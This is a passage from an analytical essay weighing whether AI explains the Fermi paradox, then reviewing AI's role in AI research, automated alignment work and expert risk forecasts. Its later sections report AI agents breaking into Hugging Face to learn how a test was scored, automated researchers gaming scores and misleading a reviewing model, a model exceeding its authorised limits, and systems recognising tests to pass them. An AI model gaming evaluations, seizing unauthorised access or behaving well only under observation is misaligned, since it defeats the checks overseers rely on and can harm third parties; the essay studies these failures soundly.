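The failure of radio searches to find other civilisations is consistent with lifetimes of 100 to 200 years, but also with much longer ones. On Garrett's other assumptions, if civilisations lasted 10,000 years, there would be about a hundred of them in a galaxy 100,000 light years wide. Garrett himself says that radio leakage like ours would be extremely difficult to detect even from nearby stars. Biologists also give estimates for the origin of life and intelligence that are many orders of magnitude lower than his. If the combined probability of both were one in a million, the galaxy would contain on average only a tenth of a civilisation, even if each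 lasted a million years. The figure of 100 to 200 years comes from Garrett's guess about AI, and the radio searches do not test it.

His optimistic figures also create a problem for his theory. One new civilisation a century adds up to 50 million over the past five billion years. If AI ruined 99.9 per cent of them, 50,000 would still have survived, and any of them could have filled the galaxy by now. Garrett gives good reasons to expect danger wherever AI appears, but not to expect fewer than one exception in 50 million. His theory requires even a patient species with a single government and no military rivals to fail. This is an even stronger claim than Yudkowsky and Soares make, since they think people who understood what they were building might do it safely.

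Garrett recommends strict worldwide regulation of AI and faster progress towards settling several planets. Distant settlements could learn from one another's mistakes and test advanced AI without risking everyone. He admits that regulation will be "very difficult, if not impossible to achieve", and that people will probably need AI to settle other planets. Thorstad's doubt about colonies applies here too, because an AI that had taken over Earth could probably reach Mars.

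A more basic problem with Garrett's remedies, regulation and space settlement, is that anyone who fully accepts his premise should expect them to fail. If AI has destroyed millions of civilisations, many of them presumably thought of both, and neither saved them. People who reject the premise may still find the remedies sensible for reasons unrelated to aliens.

### An AI that killed its makers could still spread

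The main objection to AI as the filter is that an AI that destroyed its makers would still exist. Garrett writes that machines would be especially well suited to space and could spread throughout the galaxy. If so, each AI would be at least as likely to expand as the civilisation it destroyed, and we should see machines throughout the galaxy.

Expansion would be quick by astronomical standards. Bostrom imagines an AI-controlled spacecraft that lands on an asteroid or planet, mines it for materials and builds copies of itself, which then leave for other stars. Such probes could reach every planet in the galaxy within a couple of million years if they travelled at a tenth of the speed of light, though they might need twenty million years at a hundredth.

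*Eternity in six hours* (Stuart Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) extends the argument to other galaxies. It considers designs that known physics allows and future engineers could plausibly build, assuming that people will eventually be able to copy whatever nature does and automate any task. A one-gram acorn already grows into a large solar-powered structure that makes more acorns, so Armstrong and Sandberg think a self-copying machine could weigh as little as 30 grams, including its AI. Most of the probe carrying it would be fuel for slowing down at its destination. A fusion-powered probe would weigh about 15 tonnes at launch and could travel at 80 per cent of the speed of light.

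A fixed launcher would supply the energy to get the probe moving. At that speed, a 15-tonne probe carries roughly as much energy as the world now uses in a year and a half, so nobody could send many today. But the sun gives off that much in about two millionths of a second. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that about six hours of the sun's output would be enough to launch probes towards the entire reachable universe. They also find that civilisations in millions of other galaxies would have had time to reach ours.

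Their designs are speculative, and they admit that their figure for the efficiency of fission rockets is probably the least cautious part of the work. The argument that one galaxy could be filled requires much weaker assumptions. The slowest machine they consider weighs 500 tonnes and takes 500 years to copy itself. Thirty-nine doublings would take less than 20,000 years and produce more of these machines than there are stars in the galaxy. Travel would take up nearly all the remaining time.

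*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) points out that a disaster cannot explain the silence if it comes after a civilisation has launched self-copying probes, because the probes carry on without their makers. Such probes also need AI to work. So to explain the silence, AI would have to destroy each civilisation after becoming powerful enough to do so but before anyone launched a probe, and then never launch one itself.

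Some people expect AI to kill everyone in order to take their resources. Nearly all the matter and energy within reach lies beyond the Earth, so an AI with that motive would be unlikely to stop expanding once its makers were dead, and other civilizations might see it. This makes it hard to argue both that such an AI would be fatal and that AI explains the silence of the universe.

*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* goes further and treats the silence as a reason to worry less about an AI that would consume resources without limit, though not about some other limit that civilisations run into. This argument assumes that there have been many civilisations that could have built such an AI. If humanity is the first, we should expect an empty sky however dangerous the AI would be.

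### Machines that stay quiet

The AI filter requires machines that kill or replace their makers and then leave no visible trace. The nuclear war Garrett describes might do this, since it would destroy the machines along with the people. But AI only makes the war worse in that scenario, and the war would have to kill everyone, or the survivors' descendants could rebuild. A machine might also release a deadly virus before it could run power stations and chip factories on its own, and then shut down when the electricity failed. That could happen to one civilisation, but it is harder to believe that every civilisation's AI would be able to kill its makers before it could maintain itself.

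Another possibility is that some machines have limited goals and might stop when they finish their work, as Thorstad's arguments about restraint would allow. Popov (2026), which *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) discusses, suggests a "rationality filter". As a civilisation becomes too complex for its members to manage, AI takes a larger part in its decisions. If its members wanted to cross the galaxy mainly for prestige or romance, a more rational decision-maker may see no point in going.

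*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry* accepts that human plans for space are partly about prestige but denies that every AI would stay at home, because what is rational for an AI depends on its goals. This seems right, since even a machine whose only goal was to survive would have a reason to keep a copy of itself near another star in case the original was destroyed. The paper predicts that a civilisation with AI and automated industry would send out at least a few quiet probes, archives or "seed" systems.

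Quiet expansion might well escape notice, and Hanson accepts that people would have trouble detecting small colonies in the asteroid belt. But he expects competition to reward whoever uses more of the available material, so small colonies would eventually face more expansionist neighbours. He raises the same objection to an older theory from Carl Sagan and William Newman, that civilisations either destroy themselves or outgrow aggression and expansion. Each of these accounts has to be true of nearly every civilisation because, as Bostrom points out, a single exception is enough to start a wave of expansion.

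Dougan (2026), in *The Great Filter hypothesis*, offers a different explanation for why we see no alien machines. He proposes that intelligent species learn medicine and contraception, have fewer children and eventually die out. This extends MacAskill's worry about falling birth rates to extinction. In Dougan's account, machines take over more of the work but remain tools, and they stop when the last of their makers dies. He infers from the absence of machines in the sky that machines will never become conscious.

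But bacteria spread without being conscious, and a machine could too. To explain the silence, falling birth rates would also have to affect every group within every species. If 1 per cent of a population doubled each generation while the rest halved, that group would be the majority after four generations, provided its children kept their parents' habits. Depopulation could greatly reduce a civilisation's numbers, but it is unlikely to end nearly all civilisations.

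### What follows from the silence

A small calculation shows how much we can conclude from the silence. Suppose someone has five hypotheses about what usually happens in the universe and thinks them equally likely. Under the two in which something expands, the chance of a silent sky is only 1 per cent, while under the other three silence is certain. The last column shows each starting probability multiplied by the chance of silence under that hypothesis, then rescaled so that the column adds up to 100 per cent.

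| What usually happens | Starting probability | Chance of silence | Probability given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life is rare | 20% | 100% | 33.1% |
| Civilisations die before they build advanced AI | 20% | 100% | 33.1% |
| AI kills its makers and stays quiet | 20% | 100% | 33.1% |
| AI kills its makers and expands | 20% | 1% | 0.3% |
| AI is safe and expands with its makers | 20% | 1% | 0.3% |

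The silence of the universe is equally strong evidence against a deadly AI that expands through space and a safe one that does. It also fits extinction without AI just as well as extinction by an AI that leaves no visible trace. If civilisations need advanced AI to survive, we would expect many to die out for lack of it, and if advanced AI is fatal, we would expect many to die out because of it. The sky would look equally empty from Earth in either case.

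Estimating humanity's own prospects also requires an assumption about what happens here if life is rare. Suppose that in that case humanity is certain to build advanced AI and has an even chance of surviving it. Taking the silence into account then leaves the chance that AI destroys humanity at 50 per cent, but it raises the chance that humanity dies out before building advanced AI from 20 to 33 per cent and lowers its chance of surviving from 30 to 17 per cent.

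The result depends on the starting probabilities. If rare life begins at 80 per cent and the other four hypotheses at 5 per cent each, silence raises rare life to 89 per cent, while death without AI and death by quiet AI each rise only to 5.5 per cent. The list also leaves out a civilisation that builds safe AI and stays at home. If this is added and all six hypotheses start out equally likely, it ends at 25 per cent, as do rare life and the two quiet deaths. The silence is then much less alarming, because a quiet civilisation might be thriving.

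### Weighting hypotheses by their observers

In *SIA doomsday*, Katja Grace (2010) argues that people who reason in this way have overlooked their own existence as evidence. She uses the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), which tells people to favour a hypothesis in proportion to the number of observers it predicts that they could be. Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin, then wakes one person if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. Someone who wakes up, knows the set-up and accepts the assumption will consider tails a thousand times as likely as heads.

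The same weighting favours a filter that lies ahead. Rare life would explain the silence, and so would common life if civilisations die soon after reaching humanity's stage, but the second hypothesis predicts far more observers in humanity's position. In the five-hypothesis example, suppose that each of the other hypotheses gives a thousand times as many civilisations at our stage as rare life does. The probability of rare life then falls from 33 per cent to 0.05 per cent. Death without AI and death by quiet AI remain equally likely, each rising to about 49 per cent.

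Grace's thesis of the same year, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, applies three principles for reasoning about one's own place in the world, at most one of which can be correct. She finds that all three make human extinction more likely than people would otherwise think, although the self-sampling assumption gives a different result for some values of the model's parameters. Her conclusion therefore depends somewhat less on SIA, but it still requires one of the three principles, or another with the same effect, to be correct.

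Although SIA supports a gloomy argument here, people often use it to escape another one. The *doomsday argument* holds that a person should be surprised to find herself among the earliest humans, and should therefore expect humanity to end before very many more are born. SIA cancels this by favouring a longer human history, which contains more people. Grace addresses the apparent conflict in *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument*. A universe where life starts easily has more civilisations at your stage, and so more people who could be you, while a longer human future adds no one at your place in history.

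*SIA won't doom you* objects to Grace's reasoning on the grounds that arguments about the filter depend on time, and we know roughly how old the galaxy is. If civilisations have only just become common, perhaps because some danger to the whole galaxy has recently faded, none has had time to spread, and the silence doesn't require a filter ahead. This would normally be a remarkable coincidence, since planets differ in age by billions of years and a head start of twenty million years would be enough time to spread. But SIA also favours a recent surge of civilisations, because it would put many observers at our stage. A discussion of *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* grants that this effect would be large, but considers a very sudden increase improbable to begin with and hard to quantify.

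The conclusion also depends on how pessimistic someone was about space travel at the start. Someone certain that at least one civilisation in a hundred expands could not conclude, under any weighting by observers, that only one in a billion does. But if they thought one in a billion even slightly possible, the weighting could make it the leading hypothesis. SIA therefore makes the conclusion depend heavily on the most extreme possibilities, which people are worst at judging.

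SIA also leads to conclusions that many people find absurd. In one of Bostrom's thought experiments, physicists have narrowed the laws of nature to two theories, one of which predicts a trillion times as many observers as the other. A "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother with the experiment that would decide between them, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times as likely. Grace's argument relies on the same kind of inference, from the number of observers to a fact about biology or AI.

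Computer simulations pose a further problem, because a very advanced civilisation might simulate so many people like us that they far outnumber those who live on real planets. SIA would then favour the hypothesis that some civilisation survived, expanded and created us. Someone who follows this reasoning to the end should believe that they are probably in a simulation and draw no strong conclusion about filters outside it, so anyone who stops at Grace's conclusion needs a reason for stopping there.

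*Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News* approaches the question through decisions instead of probabilities. It observes that a universe with a late filter contains somewhat more life than one with an early filter, so a person choosing between whole universes might prefer the late filter. This is a fair point, but it offers little reassurance about humanity's own survival.

### Whether the silence needs explaining

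The Fermi paradox starts from the expectation that the galaxy is full of civilisations. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that this expectation comes largely from putting single best guesses into the Drake equation despite enormous uncertainty about the true values.

They illustrate the mistake with nine steps that a star must pass to produce a civilisation. Suppose each step has a chance of success between 0 and 20 per cent, with every value equally likely. The average is 10 per cent, and nine steps at 10 per cent give each star one chance in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilisations, and an empty one would be almost impossible. But drawing each of the nine chances at random from its range gives an empty galaxy about 21 per cent of the time, because a few low values are enough to make civilisations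 extremely rare. The average number of civilisations is still 100, since some draws give thousands.

The uncertainty about real biology is far wider than in this example. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord let the rate at which life arises vary over some 200 orders of magnitude. After taking the silence into account, they estimate a 53 to 99.6 per cent chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy, and a 39 to 85 per cent chance that it is alone in the observable universe. On these figures, the silence can be explained without a late filter, whether it involves AI or anything else.

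The result depends on treating very low rates for the origin of life as plausible. Discovering that life arose independently on Mars would rule out most of those rates, which is why Bostrom would find it so depressing. Grace's weighting by observers would also make them less likely, for anyone who accepts it. An early filter doesn't rule out a later one either. Bostrom points out that life may be extremely unlikely both to reach our stage and to get beyond it, and if humanity is alone, the silence of the sky gives no evidence about the second risk.

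Robin Hanson and three colleagues gave a very different account in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). If life must pass several hard steps to reach humanity's level, it becomes much more likely to get there as time goes on. Some stars will shine for trillions of years, so most civilisations should arise long after today, and humanity looks surprisingly early. They suggest that "loud" civilisations set a deadline by expanding, transforming the regions they control and preventing new civilisations from arising there. Any civilisation that arises would therefore have to do so early.

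"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that loud civilisations, which expand and visibly change the space they control, already hold 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume, and that humanity could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years. In its model, we don't see them because they expand so fast that their light reaches us only shortly before they do. Machines that set out from a billion light years away at half the speed of light would arrive a billion years after the first light of their departure. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, they would arrive only about ten million years after it. Few observers would live during such a short warning, and there may be no new observers after the machines arrive.

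If this is right, the five-hypothesis example gives expansion too low a probability. With fast expansion, surviving observers might have a 50 per cent chance of seeing a silent sky, instead of 1 per cent. Rare life and the two quiet deaths would then each have a probability of 25 per cent, and the two kinds of expanding AI 12.5 per cent each. The main argument from the silence against AI being a danger also becomes much weaker, because an AI that killed its makers and spread at nearly the speed of light would be invisible for most of its journey. But the expanding civilisations could equally be ones whose AI turned out well, and the model doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

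The explanation given by Hanson and his colleagues depends on humanity being early. It would be much weaker if life needs only one or two hard steps and planets around long-lived stars soon become uninhabitable. If it holds, quiet civilisations must also be rare. They calculate that we should expect even one other quiet civilisation in our galaxy's whole history only if fewer than about one civilisation in 10,000 becomes loud. If the true share is one in ten, humanity is probably the first in the galaxy to reach this stage, and the galaxy's silence is not evidence of how attempts to build a superintelligence turn out.

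## What AI systems have shown so far

The lack of any sign of alien civilizations is almost no evidence of how an attempt to build superintelligence would end, but AI companies have begun to test parts of Good's reasoning. He assumed that machines would design better machines, and he hoped they might be docile enough to help people control them. AI systems now do much of the work of developing their successors, although people still direct it. AI systems have also found ways to make other AI systems behave better, and in July 2026 hundreds of them broke into another company's computers during a test.

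### How much of the work AI does

People work at every stage of the chip-design loop that Vinding described at Intel. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now publishes a measure of how much of the work in its own research has shifted from people to AI. The scale, from the research organisation Epoch AI, runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

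Claude led less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* By August, more than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, but none had reached AL5. At AL5, an AI would find a problem, decide how to respond, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement.

Anthropic produced these figures itself from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to make the ratings. Doing a quarter of the work also does not necessarily produce a quarter of the progress, since the tasks people hand over first may be the ones that matter least. The rise is large enough that something has clearly changed, but outsiders cannot yet check how much. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company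 plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside it with access comparable to its employees'.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced in September that it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By the company's own measurement, its agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence, were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour by mid-August. This includes time when agents run without finding anything useful. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

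Other figures from OpenAI show that the agents still depend on people. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had much more computing power than the year before, so the increase can't all be attributed to AI.

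Good's machine would surpass people at every intellectual activity, including choosing what to work on. That choice may be the hardest part to automate, but people may not stay better at it for long. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, and Claude Mythos Preview did better in 64 per cent of cases in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the models of 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also cites CORE-Bench, a public test in which an AI receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce its results. AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and nearly all of the time fifteen months later.

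Writing code faster speeds up research only to a limited extent, because the code still has to be checked. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic's engineers added about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that checking it has become the bottleneck. If a project needs five weeks of writing code and five weeks of checking it, writing eight times as fast cuts the total from ten weeks to about five and a half. To cut it much further, the company would have to automate the checking too, and people would then understand less about what their machines were building.

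### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, dispute Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. They argue that it may not if ideas become harder to find, or if research runs short of something AI can't supply. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even with no growth in human labour or computing power.

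By one rough estimate, a company that puts 1 per cent more effort into research eventually makes its algorithms about 1 per cent more efficient. This raises its next model's score by about 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI ability. The cycle of improvement sustains itself if the better model then adds at least another 1 per cent to research effort. This requires research to become about 15 per cent more productive for each point gained on the index.

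Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them about four times as productive. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, surveyed technical workers and found smaller gains, between 1.4 and 2 times. The next table converts such gains into a productivity increase per point, assuming that AI gave no benefit in February 2025.

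| Productivity gain over 16 points | Gain for each point |
|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% |
| 2 times | 4% |
| 4 times | 9% |
| about 9.4 times | 15%, the threshold |

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and even that would be too low for an explosion. With a gain of 9 per cent a point, the first 1 per cent of extra effort would lead to a further 0.6 per cent, then 0.3 per cent and so on, adding up to about 2.4 per cent. AI would then more than double the effect of any extra research without setting off an explosion. This is like the case in which Good's machines improve forever but by smaller and smaller steps.

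However, 9 per cent is an average over the whole period, and the gain has probably been growing. If all the benefit came from the last eight of the sixteen points, the recent gain would be 19 per cent a point, which is above the threshold. Nobody has data good enough to rule this out. Cunningham and colleagues accept that the loop is strengthening and may soon become self-sustaining. They also say they have almost no direct evidence on how much a better model adds to research effort, the most important number in their calculation.

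A self-sustaining loop should eventually show up as faster progress. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to its September 2026 data. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it rose 17 points, or about 16 a year. If AI had doubled the speed of progress, the rise should have been closer to 30 points. This is decent evidence that it did not, but AI may still have contributed. Progress might have slowed without AI's help because ideas were getting harder to find, or it might have kept pace simply because companies kept buying more chips.

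Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because it sees no sign of the trend flattening, according to The Decoder. But the trend alone can't show whether AI could continue the process without more people and chips. As long as both kept increasing, even a loop too weak to sustain itself would produce a steady trend.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration might end early. Cunningham and colleagues consider an AI that improves only some of the algorithms used in training. If two processes each use half the computing power and AI cuts one's use to almost nothing, total efficiency doubles and then stops improving. They also think AI could become far better at tasks with easily checked answers, such as mathematics and programming, while improving much less elsewhere. Such an AI would not meet Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, but it might still be dangerous, since success at breaking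 into computers is also easy to check.

The calculation leaves out the money that AI earns, which pays for more chips and so for better AI. This second loop is slower but could make up for a weak first one. It would also give people more time to notice and correct mistakes, because chip factories and power stations take time to build.

OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028 but admits that "We do not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full self-improvement by aligned systems. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has published an essay about the growing dangers of AI accelerating its own development. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki hopes the industry will slow down.

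### Machines that help to align machines

On the weaker reading of Good's docility proviso, people use a limited machine's advice to control its successors. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried something close to this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train small AI models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery, power seeking and hiding uncertainty.

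For each kind of behaviour, five copies of Claude worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on a single chip and saw how the retrained model scored on three to five tests. It shared the result so the other copies could build on it, then tried again. The copies were not allowed to use methods that copied good behaviour from a stronger model. The overall score was a geometric mean, so a method that did very well on two tests but made no progress on another scored zero. Methods that noticeably damaged the model's general abilities did not count.

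For all ten failures, the best-scoring method also improved behaviour on a test Claude had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and, in nearly every case, to longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The improvements therefore weren't specific to particular tests, but they didn't eliminate the bad behaviour.

The comparison with people is weaker. Twenty-eight researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they covered seven of the ten failures. Claude's best method beat the best human idea every time, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, while Claude's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck makes it look better than it is. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct contest. They conclude that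 AI can supply promising methods on a scale that people can't match, at about $4 an hour compared with the $150 they paid each researcher.

They also used a weaker system to help align a stronger one, the part of the work closest to Good's plan. Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on an audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released.

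This is encouraging, but the gap between the two systems was small. Opus scores only two points more than Sonnet on Epoch's index, which is about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate. The early version had also had some alignment training, and the audit measured only the ten failures Sonnet was trying to fix. A machine much cleverer than its supervisor might fail in ways the supervisor would not think to test for.

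Chen and colleagues also caught the automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, Claude resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, it imitated the format of the tests or tried to mislead the system that reviewed its plans. None of these attempts became a method that the researchers reported. But the reviewer was also Claude Opus 4.8, so the count could omit cheating that this model tends to overlook.

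Claude succeeded at problems that people had already identified and could measure. MIRI worries most about a machine that hides its real goal, and no standard test reliably measures whether a machine is doing this. Chen and colleagues themselves expect alignment research to slow down once failures are rare or appear only after days of work, because each experiment will take far longer. Capability research usually gets quicker feedback, so automating both could widen the gap between them.

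Companies also choose how much of their new research capacity to devote to safety. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6 per cent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety. For research carried out by AI, the share was 12 per cent. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* notes that these figures are conservative, because the company counts work that helps safety and capability equally as capability work. Even so, a better research tool may not make the launch of a superintelligence any safer if people use it seven times as much to bring the launch closer as they do for safety.

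Anthropic already depends on automated systems to supervise its AI agents. About 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August, and an automatic monitor checked each action before they took it. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 that month. A separate system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automatic review, and people look at about 50 of them, Mint reports. This is a sensible use of human attention if the monitors are reliable, but if they miss the same kinds of problems as the agents, people are unlikely to discover this by reading one flagged record in 2,000.

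### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of these joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

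The attack supports the claim that training does not reliably give a machine the goals its makers intend. It also supports part of the argument for instrumental convergence, since a test score gave the agents a reason to seek access that nobody wanted them to have. To find out how their test would be scored, about 700 agents did something comparable to the bank robbery that Thorstad would refuse to commit. About 500 others didn't take part, but that alone doesn't show whether they held back or never had the chance.

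But the agents' apparent aim was narrow, and METR's findings do not show that they sought power for any wider purpose. The fatality claim depends on much stronger power-seeking than this. Even so, a machine with a narrow aim could do enormous damage if it had the means.

People were slow to understand the attack but were able to stop it. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible. That was a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public. OpenAI then shut down the service that ran its training environments, restored it with much tighter restrictions and paused some training. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that engineers can limit the harm from a misaligned system by monitoring it and cutting it off. It fits less well with their expectation that people will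 withhold power from a system until it has proved itself, since these agents took access that nobody had granted. A week's delay would also be much more serious with machines as fast as those MIRI imagines.

OpenAI caught a later problem before release. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had cancelled the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. This failure of docility occurred in one of the most capable systems anyone had built, so the problem had not disappeared as the models improved. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on a failure that stays hidden until it is too late, but OpenAI's tests revealed this one and the company acted on the result.

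### When a machine recognises the test

A test gives less information if the machine can tell that it is being tested. The agents that attacked Hugging Face evidently knew that something was scoring them, since they went looking for it. When Claude Sonnet 5 worked on the early version of Opus, Chen and colleagues rejected any solution that made that version more likely to recognise an audit. Otherwise, it might have scored better by learning to behave well only during audits.

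Passing safety tests can be much weaker evidence of safety when a dangerous machine can recognise the tests. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and it takes a hundred independent tests that a safe machine always passes. If a dangerous machine has a 5 per cent chance of failing each test, passing all of them lowers the probability that the machine is dangerous from 50 per cent to 0.6 per cent. But if a dangerous machine recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly on those, it fails only 0.5 per cent of tests overall, and passing all hundred lowers the probability only to 38 per cent. If it recognises every test and behaves perfectly, the probability stays at 50 per cent however many tests it passes.

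In Bostrom's timing model, people launch a system earlier if it keeps passing safety tests. This works only to the extent that dangerous systems sometimes fail those tests. Tests that look exactly like ordinary work would help, but no one can safely stage a realistic opportunity to take over the world, and a very capable machine might work out which opportunities are real.

Failures are easier to interpret than successes, because a machine that behaves badly under observation certainly can behave badly. But they do not show what a stronger machine would do. Some faults of weak systems come from misunderstanding the task, and these may disappear as systems improve. The agent that put a bucket over its head, for example, presumably had not learned what its makers wanted. The agents at Hugging Face are a more worrying case, since a system able to organise such an attack could probably have predicted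 that OpenAI would object. Greater intelligence alone would not correct that fault, though better training might.

None of the systems in these incidents could have killed everyone, so surviving them is no evidence that humanity would survive a superintelligence with the same faults. The faults also don't show that a superintelligence would kill people. For that to happen, it would have to retain the faults, have the means to kill and lack even a slight concern for human life.

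Good's plan has a further difficulty if each generation of machines helps to align the next, because the risk of an unnoticed fault grows with each handover. If each handover has a 2 per cent chance of introducing a serious fault that nobody notices, the chance of at least one such fault after thirty handovers is 45 per cent. Later generations could reduce the danger by finding and repairing earlier faults, as Claude did in the ten cases that Chen and colleagues studied, but the danger would increase if the machine doing the repairs was itself faulty and acted to preserve its own goals.

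Chen and colleagues suggest training a system to predict the new failures of each generation of AI models from what people knew about the previous generation, and testing it on existing models. If its predictions proved accurate over several generations, that would be much better evidence than anything available now. But they would be least reliable for the first machine able to overpower humanity, because no earlier machine would have had that option.

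## What experts and forecasters estimate

No AI has yet been able to overpower humanity, so nobody can calculate the risk from past cases. Researchers have instead asked people to estimate it. The estimates range from a fraction of 1 per cent to about 50 per cent, depending on whom researchers ask and how. They have mostly asked how likely AI is to kill everyone, and hardly ever how likely humanity is to die out without it.

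### Ord's table

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance that each major danger would cause an existential catastrophe by about 2120. Existential catastrophes include outcomes other than extinction.

| Danger | Ord's estimate for the next hundred years |
|---|---|
| AI that is not aligned with human values | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Human-caused dangers nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 |
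| Other human-caused dangers, such as dystopias and nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural events | 1 in 10,000 |
| Everything together | 1 in 6 |

To estimate the risk from AI, Ord started from what he took to be the experts' view, that there is about an even chance of machines outperforming people at almost every task within the century. His 1 in 10 therefore implies roughly a 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe if such machines arrive. His total assumes that humanity will make a serious effort to reduce the risks, and he thinks it would be about twice as high if people carried on as usual.

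Ord warned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which puts his 1 in 10 estimate for AI anywhere from about 3 to 30 per cent. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* finds even this range surprisingly narrow for such a subject. It also points out that Ord never defines "unaligned" AI exactly, so it is unclear whether his estimate includes a dictator with an obedient AI, or a gradual shift to a world run by AI.

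More than half of the non-AI risk in Ord's estimates comes from the "unforeseen" and "other" categories, which are the hardest to check. *Critical Review of The Precipice* quotes Ord acknowledging that the total is very sensitive to the few largest risks, which are among the least well understood.

In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said that the risk from climate change had gone down and the risk from nuclear war had gone up. He gave no new numbers because he had rounded his earlier estimates so heavily that the changes were too small to alter them. He thought the changes in AI were mixed. It helped that language models had been trained on a vast amount of text about human values and were not inherently agents, and that governments had begun to take the danger seriously. But the largest companies in the world were now racing each other to develop AI.

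### The persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other risks. Participants made their own forecasts, then debated them in teams and could revise them. According to FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent.

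They disagreed most about AI. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up these results with the institute, reports that the median estimate of the chance of extinction caused by AI was 3 per cent among 29 AI experts and 0.38 per cent among 88 superforecasters. Skeptics argued that an AI would gain little from hunting down the millions of people in remote places, while others replied that it would have to succeed only once.

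The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for distant questions it rewarded participants for correctly predicting one another's answers. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of extinction from AI, 0.24 per cent among the experts and 0.088 per cent among the superforecasters. Their skill at predicting answers is a weak reason to prefer the lower estimates. The expert figure comes from five people, and the superforecasters did better only at predicting one another, perhaps because they belong to a small community that has often discussed these subjects.

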